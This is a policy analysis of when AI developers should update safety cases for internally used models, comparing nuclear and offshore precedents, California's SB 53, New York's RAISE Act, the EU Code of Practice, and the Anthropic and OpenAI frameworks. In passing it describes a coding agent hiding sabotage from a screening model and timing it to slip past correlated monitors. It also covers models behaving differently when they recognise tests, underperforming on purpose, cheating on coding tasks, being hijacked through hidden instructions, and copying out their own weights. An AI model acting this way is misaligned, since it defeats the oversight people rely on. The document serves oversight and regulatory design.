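Unlike Boeing's assessment, which failed to keep up with changes to the aircraft, the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, was already wrong when it was completed. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaping fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The danger came partly from modifications, including an extra air-conditioning unit in 1979 and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in 1989.

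BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that it missed the fire hazard and was full of errors. The people working on it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and didn't make this clear to the ministry. The ministry's project team signed the work off, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without checking the work properly.

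A rule that reopened the safety case when a change invalidated it would have done little here. No later change contradicted the case, because it had never dealt properly with the changes of 1979 and 1989. A fixed review date might not have helped either, if the same people had reviewed the case with the same assumption. An AI developer could make this mistake in a quarterly report by treating several months without a known incident as evidence that its safeguards work. Requiring each reaffirmation to list the unresolved hazards would be safer.

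Haddon-Cave blamed how people had used safety cases but didn't call for abolishing them. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter, easier to understand and more proportionate to the risk. He also wanted people who knew the aircraft, rather than outside consultants, to write them.

### What carries over to AI models

Several of the nuclear criteria would work well for internal AI use because they describe specific ways an analysis can fail, which leaves less to argue about than a single word such as "significant". The criterion on different types of accident would apply if the coding agent's safety case considered only sabotaged code and the agent then gained write access to training data. The criterion on methods would apply if the developer switched to an easier test, even if the agent stayed the same.

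NEI says a change also needs approval if it reduces the redundancy, diversity, separation or independence of safety equipment. For the coding agent, this would cover dropping the engineer's review, or replacing the screening model with a copy of the agent, since the copy would probably share the agent's blind spots. The developer could see that either change counts without estimating any probabilities.

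The numbers apply less well to AI. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, so a 10% increase in accident frequency can be meaningful. AI developers have no comparable record of attempted sabotage. The lack of records also makes it risky to copy NEI's treatment of uncertainty, which counts an effect as negligible when nobody can reasonably conclude that the frequency has changed. Measurements of AI systems are so noisy that a developer could use that rule to excuse almost any upgrade.

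A reactor also has a fixed design. Its safety report describes what each part should do, so an engineer can compare a proposed change with that description before anyone installs it. A developer has no such specification for a new model's abilities and has to discover them by testing, often after training has finished. The developer therefore has to compare two incomplete sets of test results.

The larger difference is that a reactor's parts don't adapt to oversight. A model might work better when it recognises a test, and it might also look for occasions when the screening model and the engineer are both likely to miss something. Engineers commonly calculate that if two independent checks each miss one fault in ten, both miss about one in a hundred. But the checks aren't independent if a model can choose occasions when both are likely to fail, so the real figure could be much closer to one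 in ten.

The three months' notice that the offshore regulations require would also be hard for AI developers to give. It is about twice as long as the six weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement. Platform operators plan major work far ahead, but an AI developer may not know what its next model can do until training is nearly over. The developer does decide when to give a model new permissions or tasks, so it could give advance notice of those, as offshore operators do before drilling a well, even if it can only report new capabilities after it finds them.

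## How detailed should an update be?

Once a developer knows that an update is due, it has to decide how much of its evidence to renew. Delaney and colleagues recommend "proportional depth", meaning that the more capability or risk has risen since the last report, the broader and more thorough the new one should be. After a major capability jump, they expect three expensive kinds of evidence: red teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards; a control evaluation, in which a model tries to get past the whole set of checks; and an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people do harm. After a quarter with little change, the developer may largely reaffirm its old safety case and update the figures it collects anyway, such as access counts, security incidents and usage statistics.

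### Three levels applied to one model

Together with the 14-day updates, this gives three levels of report: comprehensive, targeted and reaffirmation. Delaney and colleagues don't provide a template for each, so the table shows one reading of their advice. Its example is the invented company's next-generation model, which arrived in February and was allowed in March to merge code without human review. Nothing else changes before the quarterly report in May.

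| Evidence | Comprehensive (February) | Targeted (March) | Reaffirmation (May) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of coding and AI research skill | Rerun, but drop one benchmark that the old model had almost solved | Cite February | Cite February |
| Uplift study on cyberattacks | Run on the new model | Drop, because merging code gives employees no new help with attacks | Cite February |
| Tests of behaviour when the model seems unwatched | Rerun | Rerun with permission to merge | Cite March |
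| Sabotage trials against the company's checks | Rerun | Rerun without the engineer | Cite March and add recent results for planted test changes |
| Staff vetting | Cite January, because the process is the same | Drop, because no new people have access | Cite January |
| Access counts, incidents and usage | Update | Update the figures on merged code | Update |

The company should give a reason for everything it leaves out, because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap. Delaney and colleagues point to METR's assessment of GPT-5, which stated that the model's limited ability to act on its own made some sabotage tests unnecessary. They accept an omission if the evidence would be uninformative. With a 14-day deadline, though, the real reason may often be a lack of time. In that case, the company should say so and give a date for the missing test.

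Like a percentage trigger, proportional depth depends on how much the risk has risen, not on how close it is to the developer's limit. The recommendations on misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) do take the level of risk into account. They allow a developer to make a fairly simple case while the risk is merely plausible, but call for more kinds of evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. A regulator could apply both tests and ask for whichever depth is greater.

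### Short and long documents at Anthropic

The closest published precedents cover model releases, not internal use. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 is 22 pages long and supplements the full card for Claude Opus 4, published three months earlier. Anthropic justified the short format by saying that Opus 4.1 didn't meet its old "notably more capable" standard, so the policy required no new tests. Judging by the dates, less than six months of improvements had accumulated, but Anthropic gave no figure for the growth in effective compute.

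Anthropic ran automated tests anyway. It left out uplift trials, expert red teaming, its staff survey and new testing by governments, and it skipped tests that earlier models had already saturated. The results fit Anthropic's description of Opus 4.1 as an incremental improvement. The model solved an average of 18.4 of 42 hard coding problems, compared with 16.6 for Opus 4, and did slightly worse than Opus 4 on several AI research tasks.

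The alignment risk update in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is a good example of a targeted update. Anthropic again concluded that the model didn't advance its capability frontier, but wider access still required new analysis. The document's length of more than 240 pages is a poor measure of depth, because much of it covers other subjects, such as general performance and the model's welfare. The alignment risk update takes up only five pages. It reports what had stayed the same, including Anthropic's internal monitoring, and what had changed. For example, the model reasoned more about how its work would be graded. The update also adds two risk pathways, because Opus 4.8 was going on general sale, unlike Mythos Preview, the subject of the previous alignment risk report. A misaligned model could now undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside governments.

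Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 only automated tests for chemical and biological risks because Mythos Preview, a stronger model, had been through red teaming and uplift trials without crossing the threshold for novel weapons. This approach saves a lot of work, but *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that it requires the new model to be no more capable than the earlier one in any ability that matters.

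Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two of the biological tests. Anthropic attributed the first result mainly to a grading script that had wrongly penalised Mythos Preview. In the second test, the models predicted how well RNA sequences would function. Opus 4.8 ranked the full set slightly better, with a correlation of 0.786 against 0.768. Anthropic then added an analysis of the top 5% of sequences, where Opus 4.8 did much worse (−0.029 against 0.214). This measure makes sense because a designer would make only the most promising sequences. But Anthropic appears to have chosen it after seeing the result for the full set, which makes it less convincing than a measure chosen in advance.

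Anthropic omitted only the tests that need human participants, so the critique goes too far in treating all this as a decision not to test. Its better point is that a model's general capability ranking doesn't determine every kind of risk. Opus 4.8 falls between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in general capability, but it was more vulnerable than either when attackers repeatedly tried to hijack it through hidden instructions while it operated a computer. Even with safeguards on, the attackers succeeded 57% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 21.4% for Mythos Preview and 14.3% for Opus 4.7.

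Anthropic made a similar comparison in September 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it found less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on "most" of its tests. A developer that argues this way should list the exceptions and explain each one, as Anthropic did for the two biological tests.

### Judging a change before testing it

A developer has to choose the level of an update before it has run the tests that would show how large the change is. It therefore needs a cheap first check, or screen, which could consist of:

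- a list of everything that has changed since the last full safety case, including permissions, monitoring and reviewers' workload
- a few automated tests on which the old model was still far from a perfect score
- a short automated audit of the model's behaviour, including signs that it recognises tests
- a batch of planted test changes, to see whether the company's checks still catch them

Such a screen seems to need few resources. In one of the biology tests for Opus 4.8, each attempt could use a single graphics processor for up to 24 hours. Anthropic made eight attempts under each of five conditions, or at most 960 processor-hours, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. AI models generated and scored the 1,160 simulated conversations in the behavioural audit of Opus 4.1. A screen could also be quick. Delaney and colleagues note that the 24-hour review of Mythos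 Preview before its internal deployment included checks for deliberate underperformance.

But a quick screen will miss some important changes. A model might deliberately underperform, or it might need more time and better tools than the screen provides. No screen can include a test for an ability nobody has thought of. An average can also hide a jump in one area. To place Opus 4.8 on its capability index, Anthropic used 11 tests instead of the usual 25 and compared all models on the same 11. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, only 1.4 points above Opus 4.7. Yet without safeguards, it built a working exploit in 8.8% of trials on an old version of the Firefox browser, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview reached 70.8%, so Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's most capable model on this task. But a company whose last full assessment covered only a model like Opus 4.7 could have concluded from the index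 that little had changed.

Suppose 10 out of 100 changes are major, and the screen detects 8 of them but also flags 18 of the 90 minor ones. The developer then does 26 comprehensive updates instead of 100 and misses two major changes. These figures are invented, but any screen involves this kind of trade-off. The quarterly report may not catch the two missed changes, because a developer that relies on the same screen will probably reaffirm the old case. It would help to do a comprehensive update for every next-generation model, whatever the screen shows, and to occasionally do a full reassessment after a change that passed the screen.

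### How old can the evidence be?

Delaney and colleagues set no age limit for the results that a developer may reuse. A limit in months would be a crude guide, because a description of staff vetting may stay accurate for a year, while a sabotage trial is out of date as soon as the company replaces its screening model. For each result it cites, the developer should state the date, the model version and the safeguards in place. Delaney and colleagues also want a technical annex with full details of the test methods, which would help a later reader judge whether an old result still applies.

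Some evidence is already old when a report comes out. Anthropic (2025) finalised its pilot report on sabotage risk on October 26, 67 days after the August 20 cutoff for evidence. The report covered Claude Opus 4, although Opus 4.1 had been out since August. Printing the cutoff on the first page, as Anthropic did, at least lets readers see the delay.

Citing an old result also repeats any mistake in it. While testing Opus 4.1, Anthropic found that it had misreported how often Opus 4 cheated on impossible coding tasks when told not to. The correct rate was 19%, not the published 5%. A developer that only cites old results is less likely to find such errors, so it would be sensible to rerun a small sample of the old tests each time.

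Old conclusions also depend on how the question was worded. Two days before the system card for Opus 4.8 appeared, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and called the change a clarification. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the new wording sets a higher bar, so a model that stays below it might still reach the old one. The change matters less if the comparison with Mythos Preview is sound, because Anthropic had assessed that model under the old wording. If the comparison is unsound, Anthropic has no direct answer to whether Opus 4.8 reaches the old threshold.

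A developer should compare each new model with one that went through the full tests, just as it should measure changes in risk since its last full safety case.

### What a targeted update can overlook

A more capable model can undermine old estimates of motive and opportunity, but a change in opportunity can also undermine the estimate of means, and a targeted update could easily miss this. Suppose the invented company estimated means, motive and opportunity at 0.1 each in February, for a yearly risk of 0.001. Its limit is still 0.002. In March it removes the engineer's review, raises its estimate of opportunity to 0.18 and calculates a yearly risk of 0.0018, which is within the limit.

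The company has left means at 0.1 because the model is the same. But that figure was the chance that the model could write sabotage subtle enough to fool an engineer as well as the screening model. Now the sabotage only has to fool the screening model, which takes less skill. If means is really 0.15, the risk is 0.0027 and the safety case has failed. The evidence on motive may also be weaker, because the model's good behaviour in February might have depended on knowing that an engineer would read its work.

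To catch this, a targeted update could include a short entry for each factor said to be unchanged, explaining why the old evidence fits the new setting. Anthropic did something similar for the two new pathways in its card for Opus 4.8. It rated monitoring as only a weak protection there, because the company sees much less of what happens at other organisations. The model's inclinations therefore have to make up for weak monitoring, but the evidence about them is thin. Anthropic expected no important change in them in those settings, on the basis of "a few very lightweight assessments".

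### What is known about the cost

Nobody seems to have published the full cost of an internal-use report. Charnock and colleagues count the inventory of internal models and establishing the reporting process among the main set-up costs. They expect later reports to cost little for developers that already produce model cards, test results and safety cases. They suggest making public versions by redacting the confidential quarterly reports, and leave open whether lawyers, technical staff or a separate team should do the work.

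Their expectation is plausible for a reaffirmation and for many targeted updates. It is less plausible for a comprehensive update, because most of the work is producing new evidence, and the developer has to do this again after every major jump.

Frequent deadlines can also lower the quality of the evidence. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, having used the extra time to get better at bringing out the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The company is explaining its own lapse, so its account deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the worry about rushed reports.

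Anthropic completed its pilot report 67 days after the cutoff, which gives a rough idea of how long a thorough assessment can take. Later reports may be quicker, since the pilot was a first attempt and included an outside review by METR. Even so, some tests may be unfinished when a comprehensive update is due. The developer could then send the regulator a first version on time, with the finished evidence and a list of outstanding tests, and add the remaining results by a stated date.

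## What do current laws and company policies require after a change?

California and New York have passed laws that require regular reports on internal use, but neither requires a new report when a developer's safety argument fails. The EU's Code of Practice has a trigger very close to the one Delaney and colleagues propose, but it applies to reports on models that a company puts on the market. Anthropic has a similar trigger for internal models in its own policy, which it can change.

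### California: summaries on a schedule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", such a company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models.

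The company chooses the schedule and has to tell the office in writing, but SB 53 doesn't require the office to agree. A company could choose to report every six months and defend that as reasonable. It could probably also adopt the schedule that Delaney and colleagues want, with a report every three months and another within 14 days of any change that invalidates its safety case.

The phrase "any assessment" may create a loophole, because the clause doesn't specify when the company must make one. If a company starts using a much stronger model in February and still hasn't assessed it by April, then under a literal reading it has nothing new to summarise.

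Other parts of SB 53 make this reading harder to defend. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", which SB 53 does not define. So whether a developer must reassess its internal use after a change depends largely on its own framework.

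The company must review the framework at least once a year. Under the statute, if it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This deadline applies only to changes in the framework itself. The National Law Review describes a duty to update the framework "within 30 days of any material change", which could suggest that a new model also triggers the deadline.

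SB 53 also limits which risks count. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that qualify, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. An agent that slowly degraded its successors' training might never cause a single incident of that size, though an internal-use report is supposed to address this danger.

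However, the definition avoids part of the problem with shifting baselines. It excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form, but foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) don't count as public sources. If a competitor releases a model that provides the same information as the company's own model, that information is therefore no less of a legal concern.

### What if a summary goes out of date?

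SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. The prohibition doesn't clearly require a company to correct a statement that was true when it was made. An accurate summary sent in January could become wrong in February if the company starts using a stronger model. If the company then repeated its January conclusion in April without mentioning that model, the new statement could be misleading.

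For internal use, a "critical safety incident" is the event that most clearly requires a filing between summaries. The developer must report one to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition covers only incidents that have already harmed someone. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

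If the company in the running example caught its coding agent hiding sabotage from the screening model, SB 53 might require it to report the incident within 15 days. The report would cover only the incident, and SB 53 doesn't require the company to revise the safety argument that the incident contradicted.

Lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the quarterly summaries confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

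### When is a model "substantially modified"?

One duty in SB 53 depends directly on a change to a model. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. But "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a company could retrain its internal agent every week without owing a report.

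California's statute doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides whether a modification qualifies. One company could count any increase in a dangerous capability, while another could count only a new training run, and both would have described a method. Delaney and colleagues also leave open how significant a change must be, but California requires companies to publish their answers, so outsiders can compare a company's test with what it later does.

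Some companies may not specify exactly when a modification would require a new transparency report. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law, but the document doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified". The closest passage covers only testing, and states that OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed.

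SB 53 is more exact about computing power. Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations isn't yet a frontier model, but a further 2 × 10^25 operations of training would raise the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and bring it within the law. Giving a model new permissions can't by itself bring it within the law.

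### What is different in New York?

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amended Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), also copies much of California's wording on internal use. Like California's law, it lets the developer decide what counts as "substantially modified."

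One difference is that a developer that wants a different reporting schedule has to request it and get the agreement of an office within the Department of Financial Services. The office could ask for event-based updates in return for a longer interval. For example, it might accept reports every six months from a company that promised to report any major change within 14 days. A company that kept to the standard three months wouldn't need such a deal.

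New York also has a better rule for when the deadline starts running after an incident. The developer has 72 hours from determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from learning facts that are "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, so it can't gain time by delaying its decision. Delaney and colleagues could use similar wording for their 14-day deadline, which would then start when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that its safety case had failed.

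The Act does require updates both on a schedule and after certain changes, but to a different document. A large developer needs a current "disclosure statement" to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew it every two years or after a material change to the information in it, whichever comes first. That information is the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the company would probably have to update its statement after moving its New York office, but not after letting an AI agent merge code without review.

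### Can a company's own promise become binding?

Both states require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. New York's penalty section, as published by the State Senate, lists breaking one's own framework as a violation and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a company wrote the rule proposed by Delaney and colleagues into its framework and then ignored it, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty.

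This is probably the easiest way to make the proposal binding without a new law, but a company can remove the promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A company can also avoid being bound by never making a specific promise. New York requires slightly more than California, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

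Anthropic states that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary and that separate compliance frameworks cover the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53. A promise made only in the voluntary policy may therefore not be enforceable in this way.

### The EU's rule for updating a Model Report

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models may pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can fulfil those duties by following the Code of Practice, or show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission could start enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026, but companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

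A company that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each such model, including a justification for why the risks are acceptable. The rule on updates is Measure 7.6, which is available online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The company must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

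- A condition that the company listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will. Propensities are its behavioural tendencies, and affordances are what its tools and setting allow it to do.
- The way people use the model, or build it into larger systems, has changed materially or will.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
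- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because its tests don't predict behaviour outside the test setting.

The conditions in the first example are a kind of tripwire. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, when the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This makes it harder for a company to rely on a justification that nothing could contradict, although it could still choose conditions that are very unlikely to occur.

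If a company deliberately changes a model and plans to put the changed version on the market, it must finish updating the report first. In other cases, it must finish within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for an update. It must then give the AI Office the updated report within five business days after the update passes its internal approval process. To help a company get a model onto the market, the Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company first sends an interim report.

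Even if nothing triggers an update, a company must provide one at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report or update.
- The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for each systemic risk that the company has identified.

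The last exception requires comparing the models on each risk, which is stricter than comparing their overall capability. All three exceptions apply only to the six-monthly update. If the justification for a similarly safe model fails, the company still has to update its report.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also has something like the two-step check used at nuclear plants. Under the Code, companies first run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power at run time or affordances. Depending on the results, they then broaden the assessment or carry out a full one.

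### How close is the EU rule to the proposal?

| Question | Delaney and colleagues | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What requires an update? | A change has invalidated the safety case, or the risk from means, motive or opportunity has risen. | The company has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. |
| Does a discovery about an unchanged model count? | Unclear | Yes |
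| Which incidents count? | Significant, unforeseen ones | Serious incidents and near misses, including those with similar models |
| What is the deadline? | 14 days | Before a deliberate change goes on the market; otherwise a reasonable time |
| How thorough is the update? | Comprehensive or targeted | A full assessment, but the company can reuse parts that are still appropriate |
| What is the backstop? | Three months | Six months for the most capable models on the market, with exceptions |

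Capabilities, propensities and affordances correspond closely to means, motive and opportunity. But the EU test depends on what the company has grounds to *believe*, so it clearly covers existing problems that the company has only just discovered. Delaney and colleagues could borrow this wording, since their own wording may miss such discoveries.

Like the proposal, the Code contains two tests that don't quite match. Its general test is whether the justification has been materially undermined, but one of its examples requires only a material change in the model's capabilities. After such a change, a cautious company would probably update the report, though a company could also argue that it doesn't need to because its justification still holds.

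The list also omits weaker safeguards. If a company stops having an engineer review an agent's code, this might count as a change in affordances or use, but none of the five examples mentions it directly. The omission is surprising because the Code mentions weaker safeguards elsewhere. Companies must reassess their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe it has been materially undermined, for example because safeguards have become materially less effective. The general test in Measure 7.6 should still cover the loss of a safeguard that the justification relied on.

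Delaney and colleagues propose a deadline in days but don't make clear when it starts. The Code gives a starting point but no fixed number of days for finishing the update, so a company could spend two months on it and call this reasonable. The Code's five business days begin only once the company's managers have approved the update. For changes to a model on the market, however, the Code is stricter than the proposal, because the company must finish the update before customers get the new version.

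An EU update always requires the full assessment process, from identifying the risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. In practice, this may not differ much from a targeted update, because the European Commission's text lets companies reuse earlier work that is still appropriate and makes the level of detail in reports proportionate to the risk. This resembles proportional depth, but the Code scales the detail to the level of risk at the time, while Delaney and colleagues scale it to the increase since the last report. For a model near the limit of acceptable risk, the EU approach could require more detail than theirs after a small change.

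The Code also requires each updated report to have a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why it changed, which makes it easier to tell which report should serve as the baseline. Companies must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. These presumably include deciding that a change was too small to require an update.

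### Does the EU rule cover internal models?

The Code covers internal use unevenly. A company's framework must take account of the models the company is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", and the company must assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. It should therefore be testing a future product while only its own staff can use it.

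But the first Model Report is due only by the time the company puts the model on the market. A company that used a model internally for six weeks before selling it could wait until the end of those six weeks to send the report. If it never sold the model, the Code sets no date for a report, since the six-monthly rule also applies only to models on the market.

The requirement is different for a model that the company already sells. The Code refers to changes in the model's "use" without limiting this to use by customers. If a company used a released model to write training code for its successor, and this materially undermined the justification in the Model Report, the company would have to update the report. The EU rule therefore seems to cover internal use of public models better than internal use of secret ones, even though secret models are often more capable.

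The AI Office does get some information about models that aren't yet on sale. The company must give it an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it. For each risk that has defined tiers, the framework must estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate could warn the AI Office months in advance of a large jump, but it wouldn't show how the company was using the new model internally.

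The Code's rules on serious incidents also apply throughout a model's life. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company, within five days of learning that its model was involved. As in California, the AI Office could therefore learn about an internal model from an incident report without ever having received a report on the model's risks.

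### Anthropic's 30-day analysis

Anthropic's policy comes closest to the proposal for internal models. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a set date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers all publicly deployed Anthropic models, plus internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. The only risks that count for internal models are those from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and from the automation of research. A model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualifies.

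Between these reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if an internal model could pose risks of these two kinds that "significantly exceed" those of every model it has already analysed in public. It has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that a model meets this condition. The policy sets no deadline for that decision, so Anthropic could take weeks to decide and another 30 days to publish.

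Over time, the comparison also becomes easier to pass, because an earlier analysis counts even if it appeared in a system card or another public document rather than a full Risk Report. If Anthropic releases a series of models, each slightly riskier than the last, and briefly analyses each one in its system card, an internal model needs its own analysis only if it is significantly riskier than the latest of them. The regular Risk Report uses a better baseline, because it compares internal models only with those in earlier Risk Reports.

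Anthropic once used a fixed baseline. According to its policy page, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A named model is a clearer reference point than "all models" analysed so far, but as models improve, every new one will exceed it, so the promise will eventually require a report for every frontier model. Like the abandoned fourfold trigger, the promise predates the policy's February 2026 rewrite.

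The current trigger applies to a *model* with greater risks than those already analysed, so it doesn't clearly cover new permissions for an existing model. Under another part of the policy, once a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic will either keep its practices in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. Anthropic also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. If it removed human review from an agent's code changes soon after one report, readers might not learn of it for up to six months.

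In the next Risk Report, the company must also discuss whether any decision since the last report to start using a riskier internal model still seems reasonable in light of new information. Few reporting rules require a company to check its earlier judgement. This requirement would also be useful in the quarterly report that Delaney and colleagues propose, because a company could discover that it had underestimated a change.

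Insider misuse gets less attention. An internal model that would greatly help an employee carry out a cyberattack doesn't meet the 30-day trigger unless it also raises the risk of misalignment or automated research. Under the proposal by Delaney and colleagues, an insider threat alone would require a report.

### OpenAI's weaker version of the EU rule

OpenAI's framework, as it stood in May 2026, uses almost the same trigger as the Code. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its Model Report if the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined". But several details are weaker than in the Code:

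- **The six-monthly duty.** The Code requires an updated report, unless an exception applies. OpenAI promises only to *determine whether* to update the report.
- **The exception for unchanged models.** In the Code, the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances must all be unchanged. OpenAI requires only that capabilities haven't "materially" changed.
- **The exception for an upcoming model.** In the Code, the company "will" put a more capable model on the market in less than a month. For OpenAI, it is enough to plan a release.
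- **Lighter tests.** The Code requires them at appropriate trigger points. OpenAI states that it "may from time to time" run them.

Suppose a model gains access to important new tools but becomes no more capable. Under the Code, its affordances have changed, so the exception for unchanged models doesn't apply. The company must send the AI Office a new report after six months. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could decide that no update was necessary.

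OpenAI describes the published document as a summary of its full framework under the Code, so the complete version may be stricter. OpenAI must also meet its legal duties, whatever the summary contains. But outsiders can hold the company only to the published wording.

OpenAI's second policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers its approach to the most serious risks. Its test is whether an existing report is still "reasonably applicable" after a significant deployment change, which is broader than a test based on capability alone. In September 2026, OpenAI also said that safety cases should be required before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue. This would be stronger than a duty to report afterwards, but a company wouldn't necessarily need a new safety case to give an already trained model wider permissions.

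Google DeepMind has committed to evaluate a model again after a substantial upgrade, but this commitment doesn't cover reporting. If a substantial upgrade were the only trigger for testing, a developer that removed a human reviewer wouldn't have to test whether its remaining safeguards were still adequate, because removing a reviewer doesn't upgrade the model.

A company that wants to follow the EU rule more closely can copy a model safety framework that METR (2025) based on the Code and released into the public domain. The framework has a section on updating Model Reports, and the company can add a rule for internal models.

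### The rules side by side

| | Trigger for an update | Deadline | Recipient | Backstop | Internal-only models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal by Delaney and colleagues | The safety case is invalidated | 14 days | Regulator, with a public summary | Three months | Yes, if riskier than released models |
| California, SB 53 | None for internal-use summaries | None | Office of Emergency Services | Three months or another reasonable schedule | Yes |
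| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None for internal-use summaries | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Three months or another agreed schedule | Yes |
| EU Code | The justification is materially undermined | Before a changed model goes on the market; otherwise a reasonable time | AI Office | Six months, with exceptions | No report until the model goes on the market |
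| Anthropic | An internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed | 30 days from that determination | Public, with redactions | Three to six months | Yes, for two kinds of risk |
| OpenAI | The basis for accepting the risk is materially undermined | None stated | AI Office, under the Code | A decision every six months on whether to update | In some cases |

In the earlier example, the company filed its report on January 5, started using an unreleased next-generation model on February 2, and let it merge code without human review on March 9. Under the proposal, the regulator would receive updates by February 16 and March 23. In California, the company could report both changes in its April summary, and New York's Act will allow the same. The EU Code wouldn't require a Model Report in that quarter, because the model isn't on the market.

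If the company followed Anthropic's policy and recognised the new model's greater risk on the first day, it would publish an analysis by March 4. It could wait until the next Risk Report to cover the loss of human review. None of these rules would require the company to tell a regulator about that loss in March.

### Which parts of the proposal already exist?

California already requires large developers to report quarterly, and New York will from January 2027, although both states allow other schedules. These developers must also report critical safety incidents and follow their own published frameworks. These duties cover internal models, but the quarterly report can be a summary, and neither state requires a safety case.

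In the EU, a company with a model on the market must update its safety report when the model changes or a new opportunity for misuse appears. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding, so a company that doesn't sign must meet them another way. For models used only inside the company, the closest equivalent is Anthropic's 30-day analysis, which is voluntary and covers fewer risks.

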